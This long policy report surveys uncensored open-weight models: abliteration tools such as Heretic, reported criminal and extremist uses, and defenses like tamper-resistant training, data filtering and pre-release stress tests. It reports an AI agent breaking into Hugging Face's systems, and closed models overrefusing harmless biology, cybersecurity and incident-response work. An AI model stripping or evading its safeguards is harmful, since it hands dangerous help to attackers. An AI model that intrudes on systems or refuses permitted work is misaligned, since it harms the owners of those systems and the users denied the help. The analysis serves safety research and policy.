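Reports about individual users are weaker evidence, because most of them rely on what anonymous people say about themselves. WXXI News collected several. Users on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. According to Alice, someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended Heretic. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower.

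The forum exchange is good evidence that some criminals know about Heretic, but not that anyone made the calls. The person in the chat room didn't name the model, so it could have been a jailbroken chatbot. They may also have invented the story.

Advertisements on criminal forums are somewhat better evidence, because the sellers expected to find buyers. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on three underground forums that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications for purposes such as malicious code, hacking and erotic role-play. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build something similar yourself. The search relied on model names, so it would have missed sellers who did not name the model. Some sellers claimed to use GPT-J, which has no trained refusals to remove.

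The clearest extremist case comes from Tech Against Terrorism's October report. According to LBC, a self-described Nazi gave a persona to a model with its safeguards removed and sold access to it as a chatbot for $14.88, a number significant to neo-Nazis. LBC reported that the chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins and wrote a tribute to a named terrorist. CBS News attributes answers on the same three subjects to an altered Alibaba model that Tech Against Terrorism ran on a laptop. The chatbot may have used that model, or one of the outlets may have mixed up two findings.

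Neither outlet reports how many people bought access or what they did with it. LBC's headline about extremists stripping safeguards to plan attacks and radicalize children goes well beyond the evidence, which is one seller and a fear about what customers might do. Hadley himself expressed it as a fear, of "a vulnerable teenager with a Nazi coach on call".

CBS News reported that, apart from this chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups use the models. The finding presumably covers only altered models, because the group also keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which people used AI as an assistant. By July the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. One was the car bombing near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people. The National reported that the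 plotters' engineer had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives.

The best-documented terrorist use of AI involves ordinary products. This may be because models with their safeguards intact often help anyway. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, compliance in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot rose from 17% to 42% when the user gave research as the reason for a request instead of a harmful purpose. Someone who can get an answer by lying has less need to find an altered model. But the present evidence can't rule out that terrorists do use altered models and nobody has noticed.

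### The British warning about open models

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The warning appeared in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post on defending against "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They began as tools for testing defenses, but attackers now use them. The security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

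The agency said attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. "Open models" could mean either unaltered or altered open-weight models, so the warning does not show how often attackers remove a model's refusals first.

Many attackers may not need uncensored models. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 still attempted to develop exploits when the British and American governments' AI testing bodies examined it with its safeguards in place. The attackers the NCSC described also mostly used simple openings, such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems. The NCSC's warning is good evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they use uncensored ones.

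### Lawful uses

Some critics of uncensored models accept that they have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice benefits from alarm about the models, told NPR that they help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, WXXI News reported. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said the police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. A company testing whether its email filter catches AI-written phishing needs convincing examples, which a model with its safeguards intact may refuse to write. EdgeRunner's military users and the Swiss court researchers had a similar problem because they worked with violent material for nonviolent purposes.

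Adult fiction is probably the most common use that is often lawful, judging by the makers' labels and the web services. Lin and colleagues class all sexual role-play as malicious, which puts a private story about fictional adults in the same category as sexual material about children. No one can say how much of this activity is harmful without separating the two.

Other users want uncensored answers only on politically sensitive topics. In July, Multiverse Computing (2026), an AI company, released versions of a Z.ai model and an Alibaba model with the restrictions on those topics removed. It recommends them for journalism and policy research and says they answer fully and as accurately as the originals. Ko's tests of a different altered Alibaba model give journalists reason to be cautious about the claim that they answer fully. That model no longer refused to discuss Taiwan but still tended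 to repeat Beijing's position.

An open-weight model run at home is just as private with its refusals intact, so privacy alone is no reason to remove them, though people often mention it as a reason to use uncensored models. Someone may want both privacy and a model without refusals when a question is embarrassing and likely to be refused. In the data from Lin and colleagues, 390 models offered medical advice or information about anatomy.

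### Hugging Face's investigation

One of the best-documented cases of refusals obstructing lawful work comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The agent got in through the company's data-processing system and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know which model the agent ran on. By October, CBS News was describing the attackers as OpenAI agents in its account of a statement from Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite.

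The security team first tried a leading American closed model, but its safeguards interfered with the investigation. Investigators have to show a model the attacker's code and commands, and Hugging Face complained that models with such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers and used it to analyze more than 17,000 logs of the attacker's activity. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its tests, it found that GLM 5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, four to seven months behind the best closed models.

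Hugging Face appears to have used the standard GLM 5.2, as nothing in Forlini's account suggests that anyone had altered it. The model was less likely to refuse this work than the closed model. Running it privately also helped. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that a team in the middle of an attack can't have a provider flagging its account.

Jernite cited the investigation in defense of abliterated models. It supports the point that a refusal can block useful work, but it's a better argument for open weights than for removing refusals, because the team got what it needed from a model that apparently still had its safety training. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, so it had reason to publicize a case where an open model succeeded and a closed one failed. A closed developer could address the same problem by relaxing safeguards for verified security teams.

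### Paid services and a YouTuber's model

Businesses now sell uncensored models alongside ordinary ones. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai offers 144 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It markets several of them as uncensored, including a Z.ai model altered with Heretic. Its general uncensored model costs only $0.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that a customer sends, and one for role-play costs $0.50.

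Venice also commissioned an established producer to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Venice says this version refuses 2.2% of requests. Its weights are public, and volunteers have made 73 repackaged copies. On GitHub, 77 projects use the model or Venice's service, including at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Venice can cut off a customer of its service, but it has no more control over copies of the model than Meta has over copies of Llama.

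Abliteration.ai's main selling point is that its AI "doesn't say no", according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Its latest product is an altered version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is much more capable than the models most people could run at home. Hadley had warned of such a service running from a country with permissive laws, but Abliteration.ai is based in Palo Alto, California.

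The company does set some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and they can't produce images or video. It is also working on preventing violence, according to SC Media. The company can enforce these limits because every request passes through its own computers.

Abliteration.ai's co-founder, who goes by Devon, argues that uncensored models let defenders "move as fast as possible". Some cybersecurity firms find them valuable for advanced testing, while others would rather train an existing model further for that purpose. The company also appeals to developers who are tired of refusals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, for example, many customers complained that it turned down harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity.

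Critics think the remedy is much worse than the problem. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted people would use them for harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expects a gray market in which companies sell stripped versions of other developers' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that American companies are selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. These are predictions and objections of principle, and neither SC Media nor Gizmodo reports a case in which a customer caused harm, though the service was new when they wrote.

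Uncensored models have also reached a general audience. PewDiePie, a popular YouTuber, has released Ajax, which he made by further training a small Alibaba model and removing its refusals with Heretic. It runs on a home computer as an assistant that can search the web and handle email and a calendar, according to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils 'uncensored' Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*. None of these tasks requires an uncensored model. He presents the lack of refusals as part of freer, more private AI, and asks people to use it responsibly.

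PewDiePie said his limit was harm to oneself or others. On his lawyer's advice, he added that Ajax is "not designed to provide dangerous actionable instructions". Tom's Hardware found the real limits unclear. Heretic left some refusals in place in the Swiss court researchers' version of Llama, but only testing Ajax could show whether it keeps the limits he described.

### The case for unrestricted models

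Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, Heretic's creator, defended uncensored models by arguing that a model is a tool for processing and retrieving information, and that criminals will use it as they use any other tool. He also argued that a few companies decide what their models may discuss, and told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that will "lock in power structure forever".

The lawful uses lend some support to the argument about power. Models' refusals have obstructed soldiers, court translators and people investigating a break-in, and some Chinese models refuse to answer questions that embarrass the Chinese government. The people affected had no say in the developers' rules, but anyone who can remove the refusals doesn't have to persuade a company to change them.

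Hadley accepts much of this in *Guardrails Under Test*, which makes his reply hard to dismiss. He considers open models among the most valuable developments in the field, partly because they let countries that will never have a leading AI laboratory run capable systems under their own laws. But he argues that open models also give power to people who want to hurt others. He writes that a handful of committed people with a laptop and a cryptocurrency wallet can now assemble capabilities that until recently required an intelligence service, so small violent groups can challenge much larger organizations, including states.

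The comparison with other tools also has a weakness. Society tolerates many dangerous tools partly because it has ways to notice and respond to misuse, and a private uncensored model removes several of them.

Hadley has not shown that any violent group has gained this kind of power from an altered model, and his organization found only the one chatbot. The models that fit on home computers are also far weaker than the best closed ones, which makes them less useful to a violent group than Hadley fears. This gap also weakens Weidmann's argument, because the companies and governments he worried about still have much stronger systems than the public.

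An open-weight model with its refusals intact already gives its user privacy and independence from the developer. Removing the refusals adds only the answers that the developer chose to withhold, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes for bad. Weidmann's argument is persuasive for removing particular refusals that get in the way of legitimate work, but much less so for removing all of them. That broader case will become harder to defend as the models people can run at home improve.

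## Making safeguards harder to remove

A company that publishes a model's weights can prepare for abliteration in two ways. It can train the model so that its refusals survive attempts to remove them, or it can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing the refusals achieves little. In experiments, the second approach has withstood attacks for longer. But it suits some subjects much better than others, and OpenAI and Moonshot each applied it only partially in a prominent release.

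### Refusals that resist removal

Ordinary safety training does not protect a model against someone who edits its weights. Tamper-resistant training is meant to, often by simulating such attacks and adjusting the model until its safeguards survive them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone with enough data and retraining can undo any model's safeguards. A realistic defense therefore aims to make removing them so slow, expensive or damaging to the model that most people give up.

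Defenders have reported large effects, and Richard Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* lists several of them. One team cut the success rate of an attack on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. Another found that abliteration lowered its models' refusal rates by at most 10%, against 70 to 80% for ordinary models. A third designed its defense to mislead the removal software, and an attack with Heretic then succeeded 18% of the time instead of 88.7%. A fourth let the refusals be removed but made the altered model answer most hazardous requests with false information. This might hinder someone planning a poisoning, but it would also mislead a police analyst with a lawful reason to ask.

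These are mostly defenders' own results, and Young warns that a defense built around one way of removing refusals may lose its value when people switch to another. For retraining attacks, Casper and colleagues compared such claims with tests by outsiders. Defenders often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In outside tests, the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a batch of several examples, so the gap is smaller than those numbers suggest. Defenses that lasted longer tended to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

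Kuo, Yadav and Smith showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) that simple attacks can defeat prominent defenses of this kind. They concluded that the defenses leave harmful knowledge in the model, where an attacker can still reach it. They also proposed an additional form of training that made both abliteration and retraining less successful in their own tests.

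Young found in November 2026 that newer models are not always harder to strip of their safeguards than their predecessors, so developers can't expect the problem to fade on its own.

### How developers filter training data

Knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, so developers try to filter the training text beforehand, discarding documents that teach an unwanted subject. This is difficult because a modern collection contains hundreds of millions of documents or more. People can't read them all, and having a large AI model read them would be expensive.

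Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. The paper describes a two-stage method that takes little compute and is meant to produce a model that knows as little as possible about biological threats.

The researchers began with 24,453 documents on the subject and used Llama 3.3 to extract the key terms. A simple program then searched every document in the training collection for those terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them without further checks, which covered about 92% of the main collection.

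The remaining documents could go to a second stage, because a word such as "pathogen" also appears in a great deal of harmless text. In this stage, a small language model classified each document by what it was about and estimated how likely it was to contain unwanted material. The researchers had trained the model on 198,184 labeled examples, including dangerous biology, ordinary biology and unrelated text. The program discarded any document whose estimate passed a set threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous material but also discards more harmless science.

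The whole process used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. Correcting a mistake can take far more computing, because a developer may not discover that a filter was too weak until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text. One learned from unfiltered text. For the filtered models, the researchers applied only the list of terms to the main collection, which removed 8.42% of the documents. They compared two filters for a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. The list alone removed 9.36% of the documents in that phase, and both filtering stages together removed 4.96%.

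The standard test of the models' knowledge consists of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological threats, chosen so that the questions are safe to publish. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, when random guessing should score about 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a stricter version that evaluates each possible answer separately, so that the model can't compare them.

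On the stricter version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of a forbidden subject. The researchers saw no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects other than biology.

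In a more important test, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the post-training defenses. Even retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. Companies routinely retrain open-weight models for ordinary purposes, so they could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

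Retraining is harder to withstand than abliteration, because abliteration adds no knowledge. The researchers never trained the models in the experiment as chatbots, so the models had no refusals to remove. Abliteration would presumably remove a filtered chatbot's refusals as easily as any other chatbot's, but it would not supply the missing knowledge.

The ten thousand steps of retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would probably cost around $100 to rent. They used an amount of text equivalent to less than 0.1% of the models' original training data. A determined group could afford to continue for much longer. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need to collect suitable text would hold such a group back.

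Like most researchers who develop safeguards, O'Brien and colleagues tested their own work. Their models were small and deliberately undertrained by commercial standards, so the result shows that filtering can work but not how well it would work in a leading model.

### What filtering cannot stop

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a nonexpert but easy for anyone with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when the abstract came with the question. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering covered more kinds of attack than either defense alone. But nothing the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

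The researchers argue that this weakens the defense more than it adds to the harm, because a person who can find the right abstract could also read it without a model. That is only partly reassuring, since a model may explain a paper to someone who couldn't have understood it alone, and many models can now search the web. On the other hand, human experts are better than novices at finding technical answers online, so a model that lacks the knowledge may also be worse at searching. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

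Filtering also does little to prevent harms that need no specialist knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that its effects last when a developer removes an entire field of science or engineering, but not when the target is a general tendency, such as toxic language, or a very narrow scientific topic. Filtering would therefore probably not prevent extremist propaganda or stories of child sexual abuse like those the FT and Alice obtained from an altered Gemma. A model can write both using ordinary language skills and facts it needs for other purposes.

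O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about biological threats, but found no convincing benefit. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess.

### Later experiments

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text, so researchers have looked for finer methods. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, from January 2026, removes individual tokens. It also reports that a developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently, for example to make a version for trusted scientists, but that this would still be expensive for an attacker.

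Filtering pretraining data may become more effective as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced knowledge of the target subject more in larger models. But their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times that size.

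In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with active suppression. At intervals during the first stage of training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. With a model of 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much retraining data as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical text. Filtering alone also made the knowledge harder to restore than attempts to erase it after training did, which offers some independent support for *Deep Ignorance*.

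AISI's findings are less encouraging for biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Developers of these models often rely on filtering the training data, and have sometimes cited it to justify publishing their weights. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering in protein models removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but that the effect did not necessarily survive retraining. The result may not apply to chatbots, which learn from very different data, but it shows that a safeguard that lasts in one kind of model may not last in another.

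### Partial filtering in released models

OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the training data for its GPT-OSS models, released in August 2025. It reused a filter from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the cut had made a difference by comparing the larger GPT-OSS model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After training that stopped both models from refusing, GPT-OSS was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

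Halving the biology text therefore seems to have had no substantial effect. A model can still learn a fact that appears in ten documents instead of twenty. Wallace and colleagues thought this might be reassuring, because it suggests an attacker might not gain much quickly by giving the model more biology text.

Moonshot took a similar approach to limiting hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed cybersecurity material from two later stages of training but kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web.

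The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, and would have risen by 57.5 without the measures. Filtering canceled about a sixth of the improvement, so the new model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. The measures doubled the new model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails one time in five can move on to another target.

The most likely reason for the small effect is that hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, spot an error and work through a long task has most of what it needs to exploit a flaw, and a developer can't remove those skills without ruining the product. Moonshot also appears to have left the first stage of training alone, so the model could have learned a good deal about security at that stage. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the training data from the beginning, and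 its subject was easier to separate from the rest of what a model needs to know.

Partial filtering still has one advantage over a refusal, because abliteration can't restore the 9.5 points. Someone would have to retrain the model on hacking material, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is so large that few people could afford to. Moonshot's stated aim was also limited. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard allows an open model to be much more dangerous than its predecessor as long as a stronger model exists somewhere.

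### The objection that filtered models are naive

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different problem in the FT's article, as republished by The Irish Times. He said removing dangerous material could make a model "naive", so that it would not detect malicious use. A model trained without material about a weapon might not recognize that a series of innocent-looking questions leads to one.

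The studies above don't address his idea directly. O'Brien and colleagues could not have tested it, because their models had no training in when to refuse. Their experiment with supplied abstracts gives it some support, since the filtered models readily worked with dangerous material they were given. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* comes closest to addressing it. The paper accepts that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, where the model's behavior with a user is what matters. But it still considers filtering safer while no robust protection exists for a finished model.

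Ethayarajh's objection is much weaker for uncensored models. Once someone has removed the refusals, a model that recognizes a malicious purpose will usually help anyway, so missing knowledge is one of the few obstacles left. The objection matters more for intact and closed models, which can still refuse requests that appear malicious. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping text that identifies a subject as dangerous and removing text that gives instructions. A list of forbidden words can't make that distinction, though a good classifier might.

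### Testing before release

In *Guardrails Under Test* (CTC Sentinel, 2026), Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism proposes that developers of leading open-weight models try to remove a model's refusals before releasing it, publish the results and use them to decide on the release. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or none at all. He estimates that a competent team could test this in a few weeks, and wrote that he was "not aware of a single major open-weight release" with a published test of this kind.

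At least one developer had already run the kind of test Hadley proposes. Eleven months before his article appeared, Wallace and colleagues reported that they had tested GPT-OSS before its release by training it to stop refusing requests. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability. They used retraining rather than abliteration, but Hadley's article describes retraining as one way to remove a model's safeguards.

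The researchers then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an expert attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and used OpenAI's own training methods to improve the model's skills in biology and hacking. The strengthened model still did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model, although it beat o3 by one point on one biology test. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

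OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded from these results that even the strengthened model did not reach the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI released GPT-OSS but not the strengthened versions, and described its methods only in outline to avoid helping attackers.

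Hadley's complaint applies fairly to most other developers. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published retraining tests done before release. Their review appeared in August 2026 but partly reflects the state of the field in 2025. Moonshot's comparison measured how filtering affected the model's hacking ability, not what happens when someone removes the refusals, so it doesn't count as such a test. Google didn't tell the FT whether its evaluations include stripped versions.

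Volunteers strip the safeguards from popular models so quickly that testing only whether safeguards can be removed would rarely produce a surprise. The useful part of OpenAI's exercise was measuring what the model could do afterward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case tests of capability after malicious retraining as necessary before an open release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar view. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and has applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models. A common set should make it harder for a developer to choose only the attacks its model survives.

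Outsiders can run these tests before release only if the developer gives them the weights. In July 2026, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service for 11 days before it planned to publish the weights, and the British and American testing bodies used that period to assess the model's hacking ability. Without the weights, they could not test a version with its safeguards removed. Hadley said at the time that nobody outside the company could say how much of K3's safeguards would survive attempts to remove them.

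Even after a thorough test, the developer must still decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI gave considerable weight to how much GPT-OSS would add to what existing open-weight models could already do, and found that it would add little. That comparison is sensible for a single release, but if every developer relies on it alone, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last, and the abilities of uncensored models will keep growing.

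## What hosting sites and governments can do

Governments and hosting sites have rules for most of the steps by which an uncensored model reaches its users. These rules mainly concern what a model produces or how its uploader advertises it, and very few address removing a model's refusals.

### Duties on developers

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law that applies to developers. Since August 2, 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in Europe has had to publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and test the model, including by attacking it. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

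The safety duties probably don't cover the models in the FT's article. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each weight and each token of training text. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

- 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below the threshold, and Gemma 3 is smaller still. Some of the largest open-weight models of 2026 may exceed it. For developers of models above the threshold, a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as retraining, taking into account how the company releases the model. Nobody has shown that refusals trained into a model with published weights can meet that standard. Meta declined to sign the code.

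American federal policy relies more on cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave agencies until August 1 to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also required them to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and deciding whether each one counts as a "covered frontier model". The classified process covers only cyberattacks. Separate agreements between the government's AI testing center and the major laboratories also cover biological and chemical weapons, but they have no separate category for terrorism. For open-weight models, reviewers would also need to test a version without refusals, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS.

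After releasing a model, a developer can still object to altered versions on copyright grounds. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices, and if the uploader files a valid objection, the complainant has 14 business days to take legal action. These terms come from a copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy* archived by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. The Heretic project says it removed its own altered versions of Llama after a legal notice was sent on Meta's behalf.

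Other developers would have weaker grounds to object. OpenAI released GPT-OSS under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone alter and republish it, and Alibaba has used the same license for many of its Qwen models. Copyright also may not protect weights at all, since a training program rather than a person sets their values.

### Duties on people who alter models

Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take on a developer's duties. According to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the person can't find out how much that was, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, which is at least a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3 × 10²².

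Abliteration uses far less computation than the lowest threshold. A fast home graphics card performs perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the ten minutes the FT needed would come to about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations. The card would have to run for around ten years to reach the threshold.

The amount of computing used to change a model is a reasonable guide to whether it has gained new abilities, so a computing threshold works for ordinary retraining. Abliteration adds no abilities, but it removes safeguards that the developer may have relied on when it judged the model safe to release. Lowering the threshold far enough to cover abliteration would also impose a developer's paperwork on almost everyone who adapts a model for a harmless purpose. A rule aimed at abliteration would have to describe the change instead of measuring the computing used.

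British lawmakers have come closer to regulating the tool, but only for one kind of harm. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed making it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to create images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. Making or possessing such images was already a crime, whatever software produced them.

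This offense would fit an image model retrained on abuse pictures well, but it fits a text model without refusals badly, because a text model writes stories instead of producing images and the person who altered it usually wanted it to answer everything. The offense therefore probably wouldn't cover the altered Gemma that wrote abuse stories for the FT and Alice, although other laws could apply to the stories.

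### GitHub's rule on dual-use code

GitHub bans using its site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", which it defines as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service and data loss. It allows dual-use code, meaning code with both harmful and legitimate uses, and assumes that people who publish it have good intentions.

GitHub makes an exception for "very widespread abuse". If attackers are using the site to deliver malware, the company may restrict the copy involved, usually by making visitors log in. It removes code only as a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where it can, and doesn't try to remove every copy from the site.

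Heretic seems to be allowed even under a strict reading of GitHub's rules, because weapons advice and abuse stories aren't technical harms in GitHub's sense. The exception doesn't cover Heretic either, because that exception is meant for interrupting an attack in progress.

GitHub could write a rule for software like Heretic, as it set out to do for deepfake tools. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) suggested following GitHub's malware policy, which bans actively harmful projects and permits dual-use ones. The same approach would probably leave Heretic in place, since its stated purpose is to remove refusals in general, which some people have lawful reasons to do. An outright ban would achieve little now that the program is also on Codeberg.

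### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face's written policy is stricter. It bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The company can delete content and suspend or close accounts. Another clause lets it act case by case against material outside the listed categories as machine learning develops, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria for doing so. Hugging Face therefore has the authority to remove uncensored models.

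It is hard to decide what an altered model was designed for. Most uncensored models can write malicious code on request, but so can some intact ones. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, Stokel-Walker reported. A ban on every model that can generate malicious code would also remove many of the best ordinary programming models.

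In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up the same uploader's other altered models, including another version of GLM-5.3, and similarly advertised models from other people. The makers of one of those said they had tested it on writing ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

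If the site acts only on a model's name or description, an uploader can comply by deleting a few words. Deleting them would still make the models harder for criminals to find. But the models that stayed up suggest that the company applies even this standard only to models it notices. Users can report a repository, and Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a report opens a public discussion.

Hugging Face's handling of sexual deepfakes looks similar, although the rules on deepfakes are easier to apply. In July 2025, journalists sent the company links to image and video models made to imitate real people, including teenage celebrities. It removed some, left others up and didn't ban the prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A year later, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026)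 reported that researchers had again found models on the site that would generate nonconsensual deepfakes.

Hugging Face can move quickly when a violation is obvious, as it did with the five malicious repositories in November. A hidden trojan has no lawful use, so the company did not have to weigh legitimate uses against the harm.

### The Australian rule on model hosts

An Australian industry standard from 2024 has had the most direct effect of any law on Hugging Face's policy so far. It regulates "model distribution platforms". According to a summary by eSafety (2026), the country's online safety regulator, these platforms may have to enforce policies against the worst kinds of illegal material, provide ways to report it, and require users to reduce the risk that a model will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

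In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to create abuse material, some of it depicting real children. Account holders everywhere must now take steps to limit this risk in the models they upload, and Hugging Face must enforce the new terms when it learns of a breach. Companies that don't comply with the standard face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

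The announcement dealt with image generators and "nudify" tools, but Hugging Face's terms are worded more broadly. Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate either kind of material. Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result has raised that risk, unless they add some other protection. Altered models have produced both kinds of material in tests.

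On that reading, thousands of uncensored text models may already violate the terms. But the word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and an uploader could reply that a warning or an age check qualifies as an appropriate step. The regulator could settle this by asking Hugging Face how it applies the terms to text models.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to let people report illegal content and to give reasons when they remove it. The Act doesn't make a model illegal merely for answering harmful requests, so a site has no legal duty to delete a model just because someone reports that it is uncensored.

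### Nvidia's planned purchase

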